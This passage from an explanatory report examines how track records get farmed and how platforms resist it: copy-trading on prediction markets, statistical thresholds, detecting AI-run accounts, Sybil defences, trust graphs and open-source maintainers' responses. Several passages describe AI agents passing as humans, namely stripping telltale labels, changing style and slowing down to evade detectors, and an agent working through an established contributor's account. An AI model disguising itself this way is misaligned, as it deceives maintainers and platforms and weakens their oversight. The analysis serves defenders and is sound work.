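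Much of that advantage may come from idle wallets. When Jia and Sun used past profit to predict whether each wallet would make money the following week, their Brier score improved from 0.249 to 0.231. Without the wallets whose profit the previous week was exactly zero, it improved only from 0.248 to 0.246. A wallet with no profit or loss probably had no open bets, and it is easy to predict that an idle wallet won't make money. In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues also found that monthly performance on Polymarket was modestly persistent, but they warn that this may reflect which traders are in the sample rather than skill.

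Jia and Sun then built a system that copied selected trades by these wallets. In a simulation using real market prices, 283 purchases costing about $693 earned $44, but the system would have lost $12 without a single bet on the price of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which made $56. The real-money version made 20 purchases of about $1 each and lost $3.04. It bought at a worse price than the original trader 13 times and at a better price twice, and the typical gap was one cent per contract. Half of its purchases took at least 112 seconds to be confirmed.

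These twenty small bets show how a follower can lose money copying a trader with a deserved record, though twenty bets in less than a week are too few to show that copying never works. If a trader pays 60 cents for a contract worth 60.5 cents, she has a small edge, but a follower who pays 61 cents has none. A trader who knows that people are copying her could also buy first and sell to them at the higher price, so a farmed trading record might be profitable even if nobody pays for her advice.

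### How the threshold tightens

A 5% threshold is reasonable for testing one trader chosen in advance, but a platform that applies it to all its accounts will pass many guessers. The table assumes that every account is guessing. The third column is 5% divided by the number of accounts. This rule, called the Bonferroni correction, keeps the chance of passing even one guesser to 5% or less.

| Accounts tested | Guessers expected to pass at 5% | Corrected threshold | Perfect even-odds record needed |
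|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% | 5 questions |
| 100 | 5 | 0.05% | 11 questions |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.0005% | 18 questions |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 0.000005% | 25 questions |

Each time the number of accounts doubles, a trader needs a perfect record about one question longer. Testing more accounts also requires more simulations. With 10,000 altered histories, the smallest p-value above zero is 0.01%, which is small enough to test about 500 accounts but not a million.

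The correction works even if one operator secretly controls some of the accounts and coordinates their guesses, as long as the platform counts every account, including any the operator has abandoned. The platform doesn't need to know which accounts are the operator's.

Such a strict threshold also rejects real experts with short records. Someone who gets 80% of even-odds questions right has less than a 0.4% chance of getting 25 in a row right. She needs a longer record. On 100 questions she would typically get about 80 right, which a guesser would manage less than once in a billion attempts.

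A platform that can tolerate a few mistakes has a gentler option, which is to limit the share of guessers among the accounts that pass. It ranks all N accounts from the lowest p-value to the highest and passes the longest list of k accounts whose last p-value is at most

(k/N) × the share of mistakes it will accept

Suppose a platform tests 1,000 accounts for skill and will accept that 5% of those it passes are guessing. It ranks the accounts by p-value and can pass the top 100 if the hundredth has a p-value of 0.5% or less. Even if all 1,000 accounts were guessing, only about five would do that well, so guessers should make up at most about 5% of the 100 that pass.

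These calculations are badly wrong if related bets count as separate successes in the p-values. Someone who wins ten bets on the same election may have been right about only one thing. Jia and Sun tested this on simulated traders whose skill they knew, using a stricter version of the ranking method. When the test accounted for the links between bets, 0.4% to 0.6% of its discoveries were false, compared with 12.5% to 39.4% when it didn't. They knew which simulated bets were related, but someone testing real traders has to work that out.

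### Is this account run by an AI?

Many AI coding agents label their work. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, a 2026 census of 180 million repositories, searched for traces such as agents' email addresses and phrases in the descriptions of code changes. It found 385,668 commits containing "Generated by Replit" (Replit is a coding tool). This is a good way to count agents that leave such labels, but an operator who wants an agent's work to pass for a person's can remove them.

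Agents also have recognisable habits. Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, trained software to tell which of five agents had written a pull request. Its F1 score was 97.2% out of a possible 100%. F1 combines the share of a detector's positive answers that are right with the share of real cases it finds. But the detector only chooses among those five agents, so it doesn't separate agents from people.

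A later version, *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026), compared 33,580 pull requests from the same five agents with 6,618 from people, after removing names and labels that gave the agents away. The detector distinguished AI from human requests with a balanced F1 of 89%, or 85% when given only the title and description. If it misclassified AI and human requests at the same rate, an F1 of 89% would mean wrongly flagging about 11% of human requests as AI. Nearly all the information that identified a particular agent came from how it described its changes, and the code added very little.

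The labels Ghaleb used to check the detector weren't entirely reliable either. At least 5% of the pull requests labeled human mentioned help from an AI agent, and other people may have used one without saying so. Many developers run an agent on their own computer and submit its work under their own name, with anything from careful review to none. It isn't obvious whether such an account counts as "run by an AI".

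AI-written text is an even weaker sign. *How are AI agents used?*, a 2026 study of software tools for AI agents, checked 197 repositories in two ways. It ran a commercial detector, Pangram, on each repository's introductory page, and it searched the repository's history and files for evidence that a coding agent had worked on it. The two results agreed for only 53.3% of the repositories. In 61 cases Pangram classified the page as AI-written but the repository showed no trace of a coding agent, and in 31 it was the other way round. Both results could often be right, because a programmer may write all her own code and ask a chatbot to describe it.

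Social media bots are no easier to identify. According to *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a 2026 review, language models have made it useless to look for bad grammar or simple repetition. The review describes a newer method that detects sudden changes in an account's writing style, which can suggest that its owner sold it or handed it to a bot. This might help in a case like Fedora's, where an agent was using an established contributor's account, but it could also flag someone who had just started using an AI tool to correct her English.

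Zhao and Qi (2026), in *MAG-Bot*, had several language models examine different aspects of 585 Twitter accounts and combined their findings. This raised accuracy from 58% with a single model to 70%, and the share of bots detected from 60% to 83%. But the published figures imply that about 420 of the accounts were bots, so labeling every account a bot would have been 72% accurate. They also imply that the system mislabeled roughly 100 of the 160 or so human accounts as bots.

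Better laboratory results may not carry over to real use. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity*, another 2026 review, argues that standard tests overstate how well bot detectors work because they pick the human accounts at random, and a typical person posts rarely and is easy to tell from a bot. The review recommends including honest people who post as often as bots do, and warns that detectors often fail when bots adopt new personas.

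An agent can leave out its name and change its writing style so that it doesn't sound like an AI, but it has to slow down to look human. Kai Gritun's 103 pull requests in two weeks would be remarkable for a human volunteer. An operator could run more accounts, each at a believable pace, but a detector would then have more accounts to connect.

Even a perfect detector of AI accounts wouldn't show whether a record is deserved. Metaculus's best bots earned their scores on difficult questions, while the people who collected credit for old pull requests had done no useful work. Knowing that an account is an AI matters to someone who wants to hold a person responsible or is weighing a story about personal experience. It is much less useful for predicting whether the account's next forecast will be accurate.

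### How many honest users would a detector accuse?

Suppose a platform has 100,000 accounts, and 1,000 of them are farming credibility. Its detector flags 80% of the farming accounts and 2% of the honest ones. It therefore flags 800 farming accounts and 1,980 honest ones, so 71% of the flagged accounts are honest.

If a share π of accounts are farming, and the detector flags a share r of the farmers and f of the honest users, the chance that a flagged account is really farming is

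πr / [πr + (1 − π)f]

In a laboratory test with equal numbers of farmers and honest users, about 98% of the accounts the same detector flagged would be farmers. On a platform where one account in 1,000 was farming, about 96% of the flagged accounts would belong to honest users. For nine out of ten flags to be correct on the original platform, the detector could flag no more than about one honest user in 1,100.

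A second test helps if it makes different mistakes. If it has the same error rates and the platform acts only when both tests flag a user, the platform would accuse 640 farmers and about 40 honest users, so only 6% of the accused would be innocent. But two tests that both examine writing style would probably flag many of the same honest people, such as those who use AI to translate their posts. A better second test would use private information, such as the internet addresses people log in from, though usually only the platform has it.

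People wrongly flagged by a detector are often newcomers or have unusual habits. The coin-toss test doesn't work on someone who bets on a single event, so Gomez-Cram and his colleagues used another rule to find suspected insiders on Polymarket. It flagged 1,950 accounts that opened within a week before an event, traded at least $1,000 on that event alone, made at least $1,000 and then stopped trading. Nechepurenko notes that a curious newcomer who made one large bet during an election would fit this description, as would a trader who opens a new account for each event to protect his privacy. Nobody has published an estimate of how many of the 1,950 were insiders.

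A detector's mistakes can also compound if the platform retrains it on accounts it has already flagged, because it then learns from wrongly flagged accounts as if they were confirmed cases. The review of social media integrity warns that this could silence legitimate minority voices.

The more a penalty could harm an honest user, the more certain a platform needs to be before imposing it. She loses almost nothing if the platform leaves her star out of a repository's total, but she may lose years of work if it closes her account. Hao He and colleagues say that StarScout's evidence isn't enough on its own to justify punishing anyone. Even if StarScout were right about 99% of the 18,617 repositories it flagged, it would have flagged about 186 wrongly. The researchers reported only 130 of the flagged repositories to GitHub, after checking by hand that these were spreading malware or trying to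 trick visitors.

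## Making new accounts and unearned influence costly

Catching a farmed account does little good if its owner can open another one the same afternoon. Platforms can also try to discourage farming by making accounts harder to get or by giving new ones so little influence that owning many of them is of little use. Both approaches have drawbacks, many of which fall on honest newcomers.

### Why a website can't simply count people

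In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asked how a computer can tell whether two accounts on a network belong to different parties if no trusted authority vouches for them. The only direct test is to require the accounts to do something that one party couldn't do alone.

Suppose a website gives every new account a puzzle that its users' slowest laptop can solve in one minute, and sets a one-minute limit. An operator with 500 times that laptop's computing power can open 500 accounts. A harder puzzle would shut out the slowest laptop before it stopped the operator. The website also has to test all its accounts at the same time. Otherwise, one slow laptop can solve the puzzles one after another and open 1,440 accounts a day.

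Asking existing members to vouch for new ones can make matters worse. If the website admits anyone with three vouchers, an operator who already has three accounts can use them to vouch for as many more as he likes. Even an operator with one slow laptop can exploit members who test newcomers at different times. With twelve honest members, he can pass three members' tests under one name, the next three under another, and so on, until he has four accounts.

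Douceur concluded that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under conditions that no large system can meet. The authority may be hard to notice. For example, a website that allows one account per phone number relies on phone companies, and if they start giving numbers away, the limit stops working. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that about half the papers on the problem either recommended certificates from a trusted authority or offered no solution. According to the survey, Douceur gave no method for making sure each party gets only one certificate.

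### Newcomers pay for other people's fresh starts

People can also escape a bad record if new accounts are easy to create. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) model a large group of players who meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. After each round, some players leave for good and new ones replace them.

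When nobody can change names, players can cooperate with everyone except those who cheated in the previous round, so cheating isn't worthwhile. If players can change names freely, a cheater can collect her 2 points and return as a newcomer. The others can deter her only by treating newcomers so badly that nobody wants to become one again.

The payoffs determine how badly. Let α be the share of players who leave after each round, and q the chance that an established player cheats a newcomer, who has to cooperate anyway. Cheating gains a player 1 extra point now. In the next round, a newcomer expects (2 − α)q fewer points than an established player. (Most of that comes from established players cheating her, and the rest is her lost chance to do the same to other newcomers.) The cheat faces this penalty only if she is still playing, so in a large group cheating stops paying when

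(1 − α)(2 − α)q ≥ 1

If one player in ten leaves after each round, established players have to cheat newcomers about 58% of the time. Newcomers then average −0.05 points in their first round, compared with 1.06 for established players. Over an average stay of ten rounds, each player earns about half a point less than if everyone could trust newcomers.

Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large group whose members occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement does much better than distrusting all newcomers. For instance, players could distrust newcomers only after a round in which somebody cheated, but in a large group somebody does so by mistake in almost every round, so newcomers would rarely be trusted. Similar customs exist in real markets. New sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices, and when strangers traded Magic cards online, the one without a reputation had to mail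 his cards first.

Such dues deter people only if they are burdensome, and some kinds burden an AI agent's operator much less than they burden a person. Software can do months of tedious work for new accounts without getting bored. An operator can also meet the dues on fifty accounts at once and keep the spares, whereas each player in the model has only one name at a time. He may also be able to buy older accounts instead of waiting. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes an online shop that advertised three-month-old Gmail accounts for ¥6.6, or less than a dollar.

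Platforms have four main alternatives to distrusting every newcomer equally.

| Remedy | What more accounts require | Which honest people lose out | A way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity limits | More people's credentials | Those who can't or won't prove they are distinct people | Buying or borrowing credentials |
| Stakes | More deposits | Those without spare money | Misleading people without breaking a rule |
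| Influence limits | Very little, but each starts with almost no weight | Newcomers with useful opinions | Earning influence where it is easy and using it where it matters |
| Trust graphs | Very little, but only links to trusted participants count | Newcomers with no such links | Paying for links, or becoming trusted first |

### One account per person

Friedman and Resnick described a way to give each person a single account without revealing who she is. In a paper version of the method, she writes a new pseudonym on a sheet of paper and seals it in an envelope with carbon paper. She signs the outside with her real name and sends it to an authority. The authority checks that she hasn't asked before, then signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the sheet inside. She opens the envelope and shows the sheet to the website. The website then knows that she has only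 one pseudonym, but neither it nor the authority can link that pseudonym to her name. A cryptographic method called a blind signature does the same thing electronically.

The authority still has to recognise someone who returns under a different real name. Ford and Strauss proposed "pseudonym parties", in-person events where each attendee gets one online persona. If all the parties happen at the same time, nobody can attend two, which gives a website the simultaneous test that Douceur's puzzles couldn't realistically provide.

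World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, runs the best-known scheme today. It scans people's irises and issues each person a credential called a World ID. In April 2026 World upgraded the underlying system and said it was publishing the code so that any app could use it, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). Singal's *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (2026) reports that in October World launched tools for banks that combine the credential with checks that a live person is present.

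A World ID doesn't stop its owner from handing an account to an AI agent, and World now helps people do so. In March 2026 it released AgentKit, which lets verified people delegate their identity to agents, according to Snow (2026), in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*. In DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*, the engineer explains that a platform can use AgentKit to apply its limits to each human, even when agents are doing the transactions. Someone with 88 agents could then be held to one person's share of tickets, or one vote, but only on platforms that check.

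People can also sell their credentials. The Block's *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* (2023) reported prices as low as $30, and that the company acknowledged the problem and planned measures against it. According to CoinGape, the cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT later shared a screenshot of verified accounts on sale for as little as $0.50, though a screenshot doesn't show that the accounts worked or that the seller couldn't take them back. An operator who wanted 1,024 accounts to guarantee a perfect record on ten questions would pay about $31,000 at the higher price and $512 at the lower one.

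With an identity check, an extra account therefore costs roughly what the poorest credential holders will accept to lend their credentials. The check also doesn't show whether a person's only account deserves its reputation. Ana could have proved that she was a unique human and still answered only easy questions.

### Putting money at risk

A website could replace the dues with an entry fee, so that established members no longer have to mistreat anyone. Friedman and Resnick show why the amount is hard to set. Suppose a dollar is worth 1 point to a poor player and 0.01 points to a rich one, and one player in ten leaves after each round. A rich player who cheats gains 1 point and has a 90% chance of needing a new account, so the fee must be at least 1/(0.9 × 0.01) = $111 to deter him. A poor player expects to earn only 10 points during her stay, so she won't join at that price. A fee of $1.20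 would keep her honest but wouldn't deter the rich player.

A deposit is easier on honest people, because they get it back. *AgentReputation* would require AI agents to put up collateral, which they would lose (be "slashed") for poor performance. In its example, two agents want to audit software that handles $10 million. One has done 30 security audits, and human experts judged 85% of them successful. The other has done ten, which only automated scanners checked. If the client considers the second agent at all, it can demand a larger deposit.

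The deposit, S, adds directly to what an abuser stands to lose, so the earlier condition for when spending a reputation is profitable becomes G > d(hT + C + S). Automation can reduce the time and labour in that formula, but it doesn't reduce the deposit, which is the same for everyone.

A deposit is harder for some people to raise than for others. Someone with savings that would have earned 4% gives up $400 a year by leaving $10,000 on deposit. Someone who has to borrow the money at 20% pays $2,000 a year, and someone who can't borrow it is shut out. *AgentReputation* suggests that newcomers could instead start with low-risk tasks in an isolated environment or complete demonstration tasks, but it leaves the best balance for future research.

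Somebody also has to decide who forfeits a deposit. Friedman and Resnick note that a fee needs no such judge, which can matter where participants don't trust any central authority. A corrupt judge could let friends keep their deposits or take money from honest rivals. Many farmed records also break no rule. If Ana had paid a deposit before she started forecasting, the website would have had to return it, since all her forecasts were honest.

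### Letting influence grow with usefulness

A platform can let anyone open an account but ignore most of what new accounts tell it. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, do this for websites that recommend products. Their method, the influence limiter, keeps a running tally of how much each person's ratings have improved or worsened the site's predictions. The most harm her next rating can do is

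c/n + improvement so far − harm so far

where n is the number of fake accounts the site wants to withstand, and c is the total damage it will tolerate from all of them.

Suppose a film website scores its predictions by squared error and chooses n = 100 and c = 1, so that each account starts with an allowance of 0.01. The site predicts a 50% chance that you will like a certain film, and a new member, Lena, puts it at 90%. If the site used her estimate and you disliked the film, its error would rise from 0.25 to 0.81, an increase of 0.56, which is far more than her allowance. So the site moves its prediction only to about 51%. If you like the film, the move reduces the error by nearly 0.01 and Lena's allowance almost doubles, but if you dislike it, her allowance falls to zero.

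If every film starts at 50% and Lena is right each time, she earns enough influence after seven films for the site to accept a 90% rating in full. An operator can earn influence in the same way, but only by improving the site's predictions. If he then uses that influence to do harm, each of his accounts can undo the improvement it made and do at most 0.01 of further damage, so a hundred accounts can do at most 1 of further damage in total.

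Protecting against more fake accounts makes honest newcomers wait longer to gain influence. To withstand 10,000 fake accounts, the site would have to start Lena's allowance at 0.0001, and she would need fourteen correct ratings instead of seven. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest rater grows at most in proportion to log(n/c), and that no method with the same protection can avoid a loss of that order in the worst case, because an informed newcomer and a lucky guesser look alike until they have rated many items. To protect against an unlimited number of accounts, a site would have to ignore everyone's ratings.

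The limiter needs the true answer to become available eventually, which is easy when you watch the film and rate it yourself but harder when nobody checks a claim. It counts only a rating's immediate effect, so it can miss one that makes the site's later predictions less accurate. It also measures harm in prediction error, not money, so an operator could earn influence by rating a hundred films honestly and then use it for one dishonest product rating that pays him well. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* applies a similar idea to people deciding whether to deal with one another, and keeps each honest user's worst-case loss from growing with the number of users.

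Moving trust between subjects can be much more dangerous when a platform has no record of someone in the new subject. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, studied systems that decide which AI agent should do a task. An agent may have attempted a given kind of task only a few times, so it is tempting to fill the gap with its results on related tasks. The estimate of its ability is then

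Σ (weight × tasks done × success rate) / Σ (weight × tasks done)

where the weight is 1 for the task in question and some smaller number w for related ones.

Suppose a platform knows only that an agent has succeeded at 45 of 50 payment tasks. It estimates the agent's ability at payments as 90%. A new agent has sent one text message successfully but has never made a payment. With related results weighted by w, its estimate is (w × 1 × 1)/(w × 1) = 100%, so the platform sends it the next payment. Reducing w doesn't help, because w cancels out. In Xia and Wang's test, one fabricated success was enough for an attacker to capture the system. The chosen agents' average shortfall in ability, compared with the best agent for each skill, rose from 0 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. The platform can ignore related results for any agent with no direct record, but an attacker can get past this rule by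 paying for a small direct record.

### Trust that has to start somewhere

A reputation score that depends only on the pattern of links between accounts, and gives no account a special starting position, can't resist Sybils. Xia and Wang cite a 2005 proof of this by Cheng and Friedman. An operator can copy the whole network with fake accounts, putting one of them in the place of the most trusted member. The copy has the same pattern of links, so that account gets the same score as the member it replaces. Trust graphs avoid this by starting from a particular person, such as the one asking for the score.

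Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, apply this to AI agents that buy services from one another. Suppose Marta's agent has paid a translation service $6 and a map service $4, and she wants to know whether to try a new summarising service. Two other customers have used it:

- Oscar has paid the translation service $5 and the summarising service $3.
- Nadia has paid the map service $2 and the summarising service $9.

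Each payment works like a pipe that can carry that many dollars of trust. The route from Marta through the translation service and Oscar to the summarising service can carry $3, the capacity of its narrowest pipe. The route through the map service and Nadia can carry $2. The summarising service's score is the most trust that can flow to it from Marta in total (the maximum flow), which is 5.

Now an operator sets up a fake summarising service and a thousand fake customers, who pay it millions of dollars by recirculating the same money. Its score is zero because none of the fake customers has paid a service that Marta uses. To outscore the real summarising service, they have to pay the translation or map service more than $5 in total, and the operator doesn't get that money back. Opening more accounts doesn't help, because the score can't exceed the total that all his accounts have paid to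 services Marta already uses. It also can't exceed the $10 she has spent.

Ramji and colleagues tested several versions on 66 million payments, worth $6.1 million, that AI agents made through a system called x402 between March and August 2026. They used the payments up to June 21 to rank services for 813 buyers, then checked whether each buyer's top-ranked service was the next new one that buyer paid. They also calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to make a fake service rank first for all 813 buyers.

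| Ranking method | Correct first choice | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-25 place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Number of customers in common (collaborative filtering) | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Amplified maximum flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Ordinary maximum flow predicted poorly because many services reached the limit set by the buyer's own spending and tied for first place. The amplified version raises that limit when several shared customers lead to the same service. It was almost as accurate as collaborative filtering, and capturing first place cost 23 times as much. Capturing a place in the top 25 cost only 11 times as much.

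Ramji and colleagues simulated the attackers by adding a fake service to the records and solving for the cheapest way to promote it. A real attacker might find a cheaper way by breaking their assumptions. They assume he doesn't own any service the buyer already uses. If he first ran a cheap and useful translation service, his fake customers could pay it and he would keep the money. He would have farmed credibility with real work, much as Jia Tan did. They also count every payment to an honest service as a loss, although he might have a use for the translations or maps he would receive in return.

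The costs are also small in absolute terms. Reaching first place for the biggest buyer, who had spent $12,612 in 90 days, would cost $291, so a fraud worth a few hundred dollars could cover that cost. The 813 buyers were only about 0.6% of the 136,646 in the data, and most of the 136,646 made no further purchase in the month after the ranking. The method also can't help a buyer with no history, or recommend a service until another customer links it to the buyer.

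*AgentValve* uses a trust graph to limit losses instead of ranking services. Suppose honest agents have only two links to an operator's cluster of accounts, each allowing $10. They can't have more than $20 at risk there at any one time, however many accounts the cluster contains, because each payment reserves part of the allowance. A good review releases that part, and a bad one uses it up permanently. This protection costs 4 to 21 cents for a common payment on Ethereum, whereas the median payment in the Anduin data was one cent, so it makes sense only for larger purchases.

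### Admitting bots openly

A platform that bans bots gives their operators a reason to disguise them. It can instead admit bots under a label and restrict what they do, as Metaculus does with its separate bot tournaments. X (formerly Twitter) has tried this in Community Notes, where volunteers write notes to correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes.

In July 2025 X announced a pilot that let developers register AI note writers. X labelled their notes as AI-written and at first let them write only about posts where users had requested a note. AI writers had to earn the right to publish and could lose it if people found their notes unhelpful. They could not rate notes, so people still decided which ones appeared.

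Winning over a large number of raters isn't enough to get a note published, whether a person or an AI wrote it. X's software looks for notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. It models each rating as roughly

overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

and works out people's viewpoints from how they have rated other notes. Suppose nine raters in ten have a viewpoint of +1 and the rest have −1, and ignore the average and generosity terms. Everyone in the majority approves of one note and everyone in the minority rejects it, so 90% of raters approve. The model explains this with a helpfulness of 0.5 and a slant of 0.5. A second note gets 80% approval from each side, which gives it a helpfulness of 0.8 and no slant. The second note ranks higher, although fewer people liked it.

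An AI writer therefore can't gain much by producing thousands of notes that please one side. It can still waste volunteers' time, because they have to read and rate notes before X can reject them, and an agent can write far faster than they can read.

The ratings also remain open to Sybil accounts, at least in theory. Because the software treats accounts that vote alike as people with one viewpoint, an operator could have half of his accounts vote with each side on ordinary notes for a few months, then have both halves approve a note of his own. Labelling the AI writers wouldn't prevent this, so X would still need to limit how many raters one person controls.

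## What happens to institutions that rely on these records

Most people who rely on track records don't run the platforms that hold them. A farmed record can lead a maintainer or an employer to trust the wrong party. If enough people farm their records, readers may stop paying attention to honest records too. Institutions that can't tell good newcomers from bad ones may stop admitting newcomers. So far there is more evidence of newcomers being put at a disadvantage than of anyone trusting a farmed record.

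### Do maintainers trust the wrong people?

A farmed GitHub profile can do harm only if it influences somebody. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 code reviewers from 31 countries about what would make a newcomer's AI-written pull request credible. Professional responses to feedback mattered a great deal to 82.4% of them, and evidence of testing to 81.2%. Only 23.4% said the same of an active GitHub profile. These are self-reports, and a tired reviewer may glance at the profile anyway. Still, the answers suggest that a long list of merged pull requests wouldn't get bad code past most reviewers.

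A thin profile may hurt a contributor more than a full one helps. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) examines 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had flagged as "AI slop" (low-quality AI-generated work). In 82 cases, maintainers cited the author's profile, for example because a new account had opened several requests in a short time. An operator therefore has a reason to let accounts age and give them some activity, even if it wouldn't impress anyone.

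The worst outcome would be for a maintainer to give someone with a farmed record the right to publish releases. The xz-utils attack shows how much damage that can do, but there is no sign that AI agents built the record of Jia Tan, the pseudonym the attacker used. No AI agent is known to have gained such rights through a farmed record in 2026.

### Most of the complaints are about volume

Maintainers complained loudly about AI contributions in 2026, mostly because there were so many. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimates that a popular project used to get two or three security reports a week. Some projects now get hundreds at once, and checking one can take several hours. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports he received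 in 2025 were legitimate, and he stopped paying rewards for reports.

Geerling (2026), in *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet*, reports an increase in poor AI pull requests across the 300 or so projects he manages. He thinks the people flooding curl wanted quick cash. If he is right, they weren't farming credibility, though they still wasted Stenberg's time.

*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) sorts complaints from Reddit, blogs and a mailing list by subject. It counts 77 passages about volume and 19 about incentives, including cash bounties and the wish for an impressive profile. One Reddit user wrote that "there's incentive to farm GitHub contributions for resumes", and another wrote that people were building realistic profiles to attack software supply chains. The blog post *Why all the PRs* also blames job seekers. These writers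 are guessing at strangers' motives, though they may well be right.

The flagged pull requests don't settle the matter either. Maintainers attributed only 13 of them to the author's personal reasons, including trying out an AI tool or advertising a service, and gave no reason for 439. The 1,786 requests came from 1,074 accounts, and the typical account had sent one. That doesn't look like a few accounts farming on a large scale, though one operator could own many of the accounts.

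Projects merged only 11 of the flagged requests, or 0.6%. Raskin and colleagues compare this with 84.7% in a sample from before AI coding tools. Maintainers seldom label a request as slop if they think it is good enough to merge, so any farmer whose patches looked useful would be missing from the data. The 0.6% therefore doesn't show how often farming fails.

Flagged requests were also unevenly spread. Only 76 of the 10,000 popular projects in the study had any, and two projects accounted for 42% of them. The true counts are higher, since the search found only requests with words such as "slop" in the title or label.

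### Who gets shut out

GitHub has responded by letting projects restrict outsiders. On February 13, it let projects turn off pull requests entirely or accept them only from collaborators, who already have permission to change the code (GitHub, *New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). In June it let projects limit how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once. It then let them stop outsiders from opening issues (Visual Studio Magazine, *GitHub extends contribution controls from PRs to issues*, 2026). In August, it let organisations apply the pull request limit to all their projects at once (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

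Some projects have adopted the strictest of these controls. PocketBase, a tool for building apps, temporarily stopped accepting pull requests from anyone but existing collaborators and blamed AI spam. The database SQLite takes bug reports but no outside code.

Most written policies are more permissive. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, analysed 281 of them and found that 83.3% permit or encourage AI-assisted code, while 14.9% forbid it. About two thirds require a person to be closely involved, for instance by reviewing and testing the code. Of the 188 measures against slop in the policies, 91 involve closing pull requests, 39 banning users and 26 refusing autonomous agents. Only nine restrict new or outside contributors. One of these is a rule at Mypy, a tool that checks Python code, to close newcomers' pull requests if AI wrote most of the code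 with little human input.

The Ghostty terminal project keeps a public list of people who have submitted bad AI work and invites other projects to use it. This makes farming riskier, because an operator caught by one project could lose access to many. But a beginner whom a maintainer had misjudged could lose access in the same way.

AutoGPT, a project for building AI agents, lets agents contribute but makes them do more of the checking. GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* describes AutoGPT's rules, which require automated tests for at least 80% of the code in one part of the project. Contributors must also sign a legal agreement in a web browser, which is still difficult for agents. Maintainer Nicholas Tindle says the project now almost never gets proposed changes that don't work, though many don't fit its plans. None of these rules requires a good reputation,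 so an agent gains little by farming one.

Despite these mostly open policies, newcomers are having less success. Afroz and colleagues projected trends from 2023 and 2024 into 2025 and compared the projections with what happened in 294 popular projects. People who contributed to a project only once sent 5.8% more pull requests than expected, but the share that projects merged was 18.2% lower than expected.

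The extra requests alone can't explain that drop. If every one of them had been worthless, and projects had merged as many of the others as before, the merge rate would have fallen by only 5.5% (1/1.058 = 0.945). But the number of merged requests also fell, to about 13% below the expected number (1.058 × 0.818 ≈ 0.87). Overworked maintainers may have rejected good patches, or people who would once have written a decent patch themselves may have sent a worse one from an AI. The study didn't record who used AI, so its data can't distinguish between these explanations. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests* (2026) also found that projects were merging a smaller share of newcomers' requests, without claiming to identify the cause.

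Maintainers probably shut out some honest people. In 117 of the flagged requests, the maintainer's only stated objection was that the work looked AI-generated. A project that turns away beginners may not notice the harm for years. *You can contribute if you* (2026) warns that AI may also bypass the learning and trust-building through which contributors become maintainers.

A change GitHub is considering could make farmed records more useful. GitHub says in *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* that it may let people automatically bypass a project's limit if they have an old account, belong to an organisation or have already had a request merged in that project. This would spare honest regular contributors some trouble, but it would also give an operator a reason to get a trivial change, such as a spelling correction, merged first. The current limit wouldn't have stopped Kai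 Gritun, which rarely sent more than one request to the same repository. GitHub acknowledges this gap and says it is exploring controls that work across repositories.

### Employers can ask for a demonstration

Employers may be easier to fool than maintainers, because they often see a candidate's profile without reading the code. Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, says recruiters often find and screen candidates on GitHub. Nobody seems to have measured how many people got jobs through a farmed profile.

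A project and an employer can also have different interests. Tindle suggests that when maintainers close a pull request and build the feature themselves, they can credit the original contributor as a co-author. AutoGPT already has about 800 contributors, so adding one more does it no harm. The credit is kind to people who reported a real problem, but an employer could mistake it for evidence that they wrote good code. Neil, by contrast, rejects trivial fixes, partly to keep his list of contributors meaningful. He has also declined to issue formal notices, which credit the finder, for some minor security flaws, so someone who honestly found one may now get no public credit.

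Employers report that judging candidates has become harder. *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* (2026) cites a survey of 32 people who recruit software engineers, and most of their organisations hadn't changed their methods to account for AI coding tools. In *Four Years of GenAI* (2026), only 27% of hiring professionals were confident that their methods could identify genuine skill. Some employers now ask candidates to explain their work live.

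Mentors in Google Summer of Code, a programme that brings newcomers into open source, are doing something similar. One mentor quoted in *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026) asks applicants to share their screens and "write the code in front of us in the editor". This test is fairer than demanding a long record, because a beginner can pass it on her first day. But it takes an expert's time, and it may reject someone who works well with AI but poorly without it.

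For freelance work, Galdin and Silbert suggest that employers could offer more short trial jobs. In their simulation, losing informative cover letters reduced the total benefit to workers and employers by only 1%, so an expensive screening system could easily cost more than it saved.

### Recruiting forecasters takes longer

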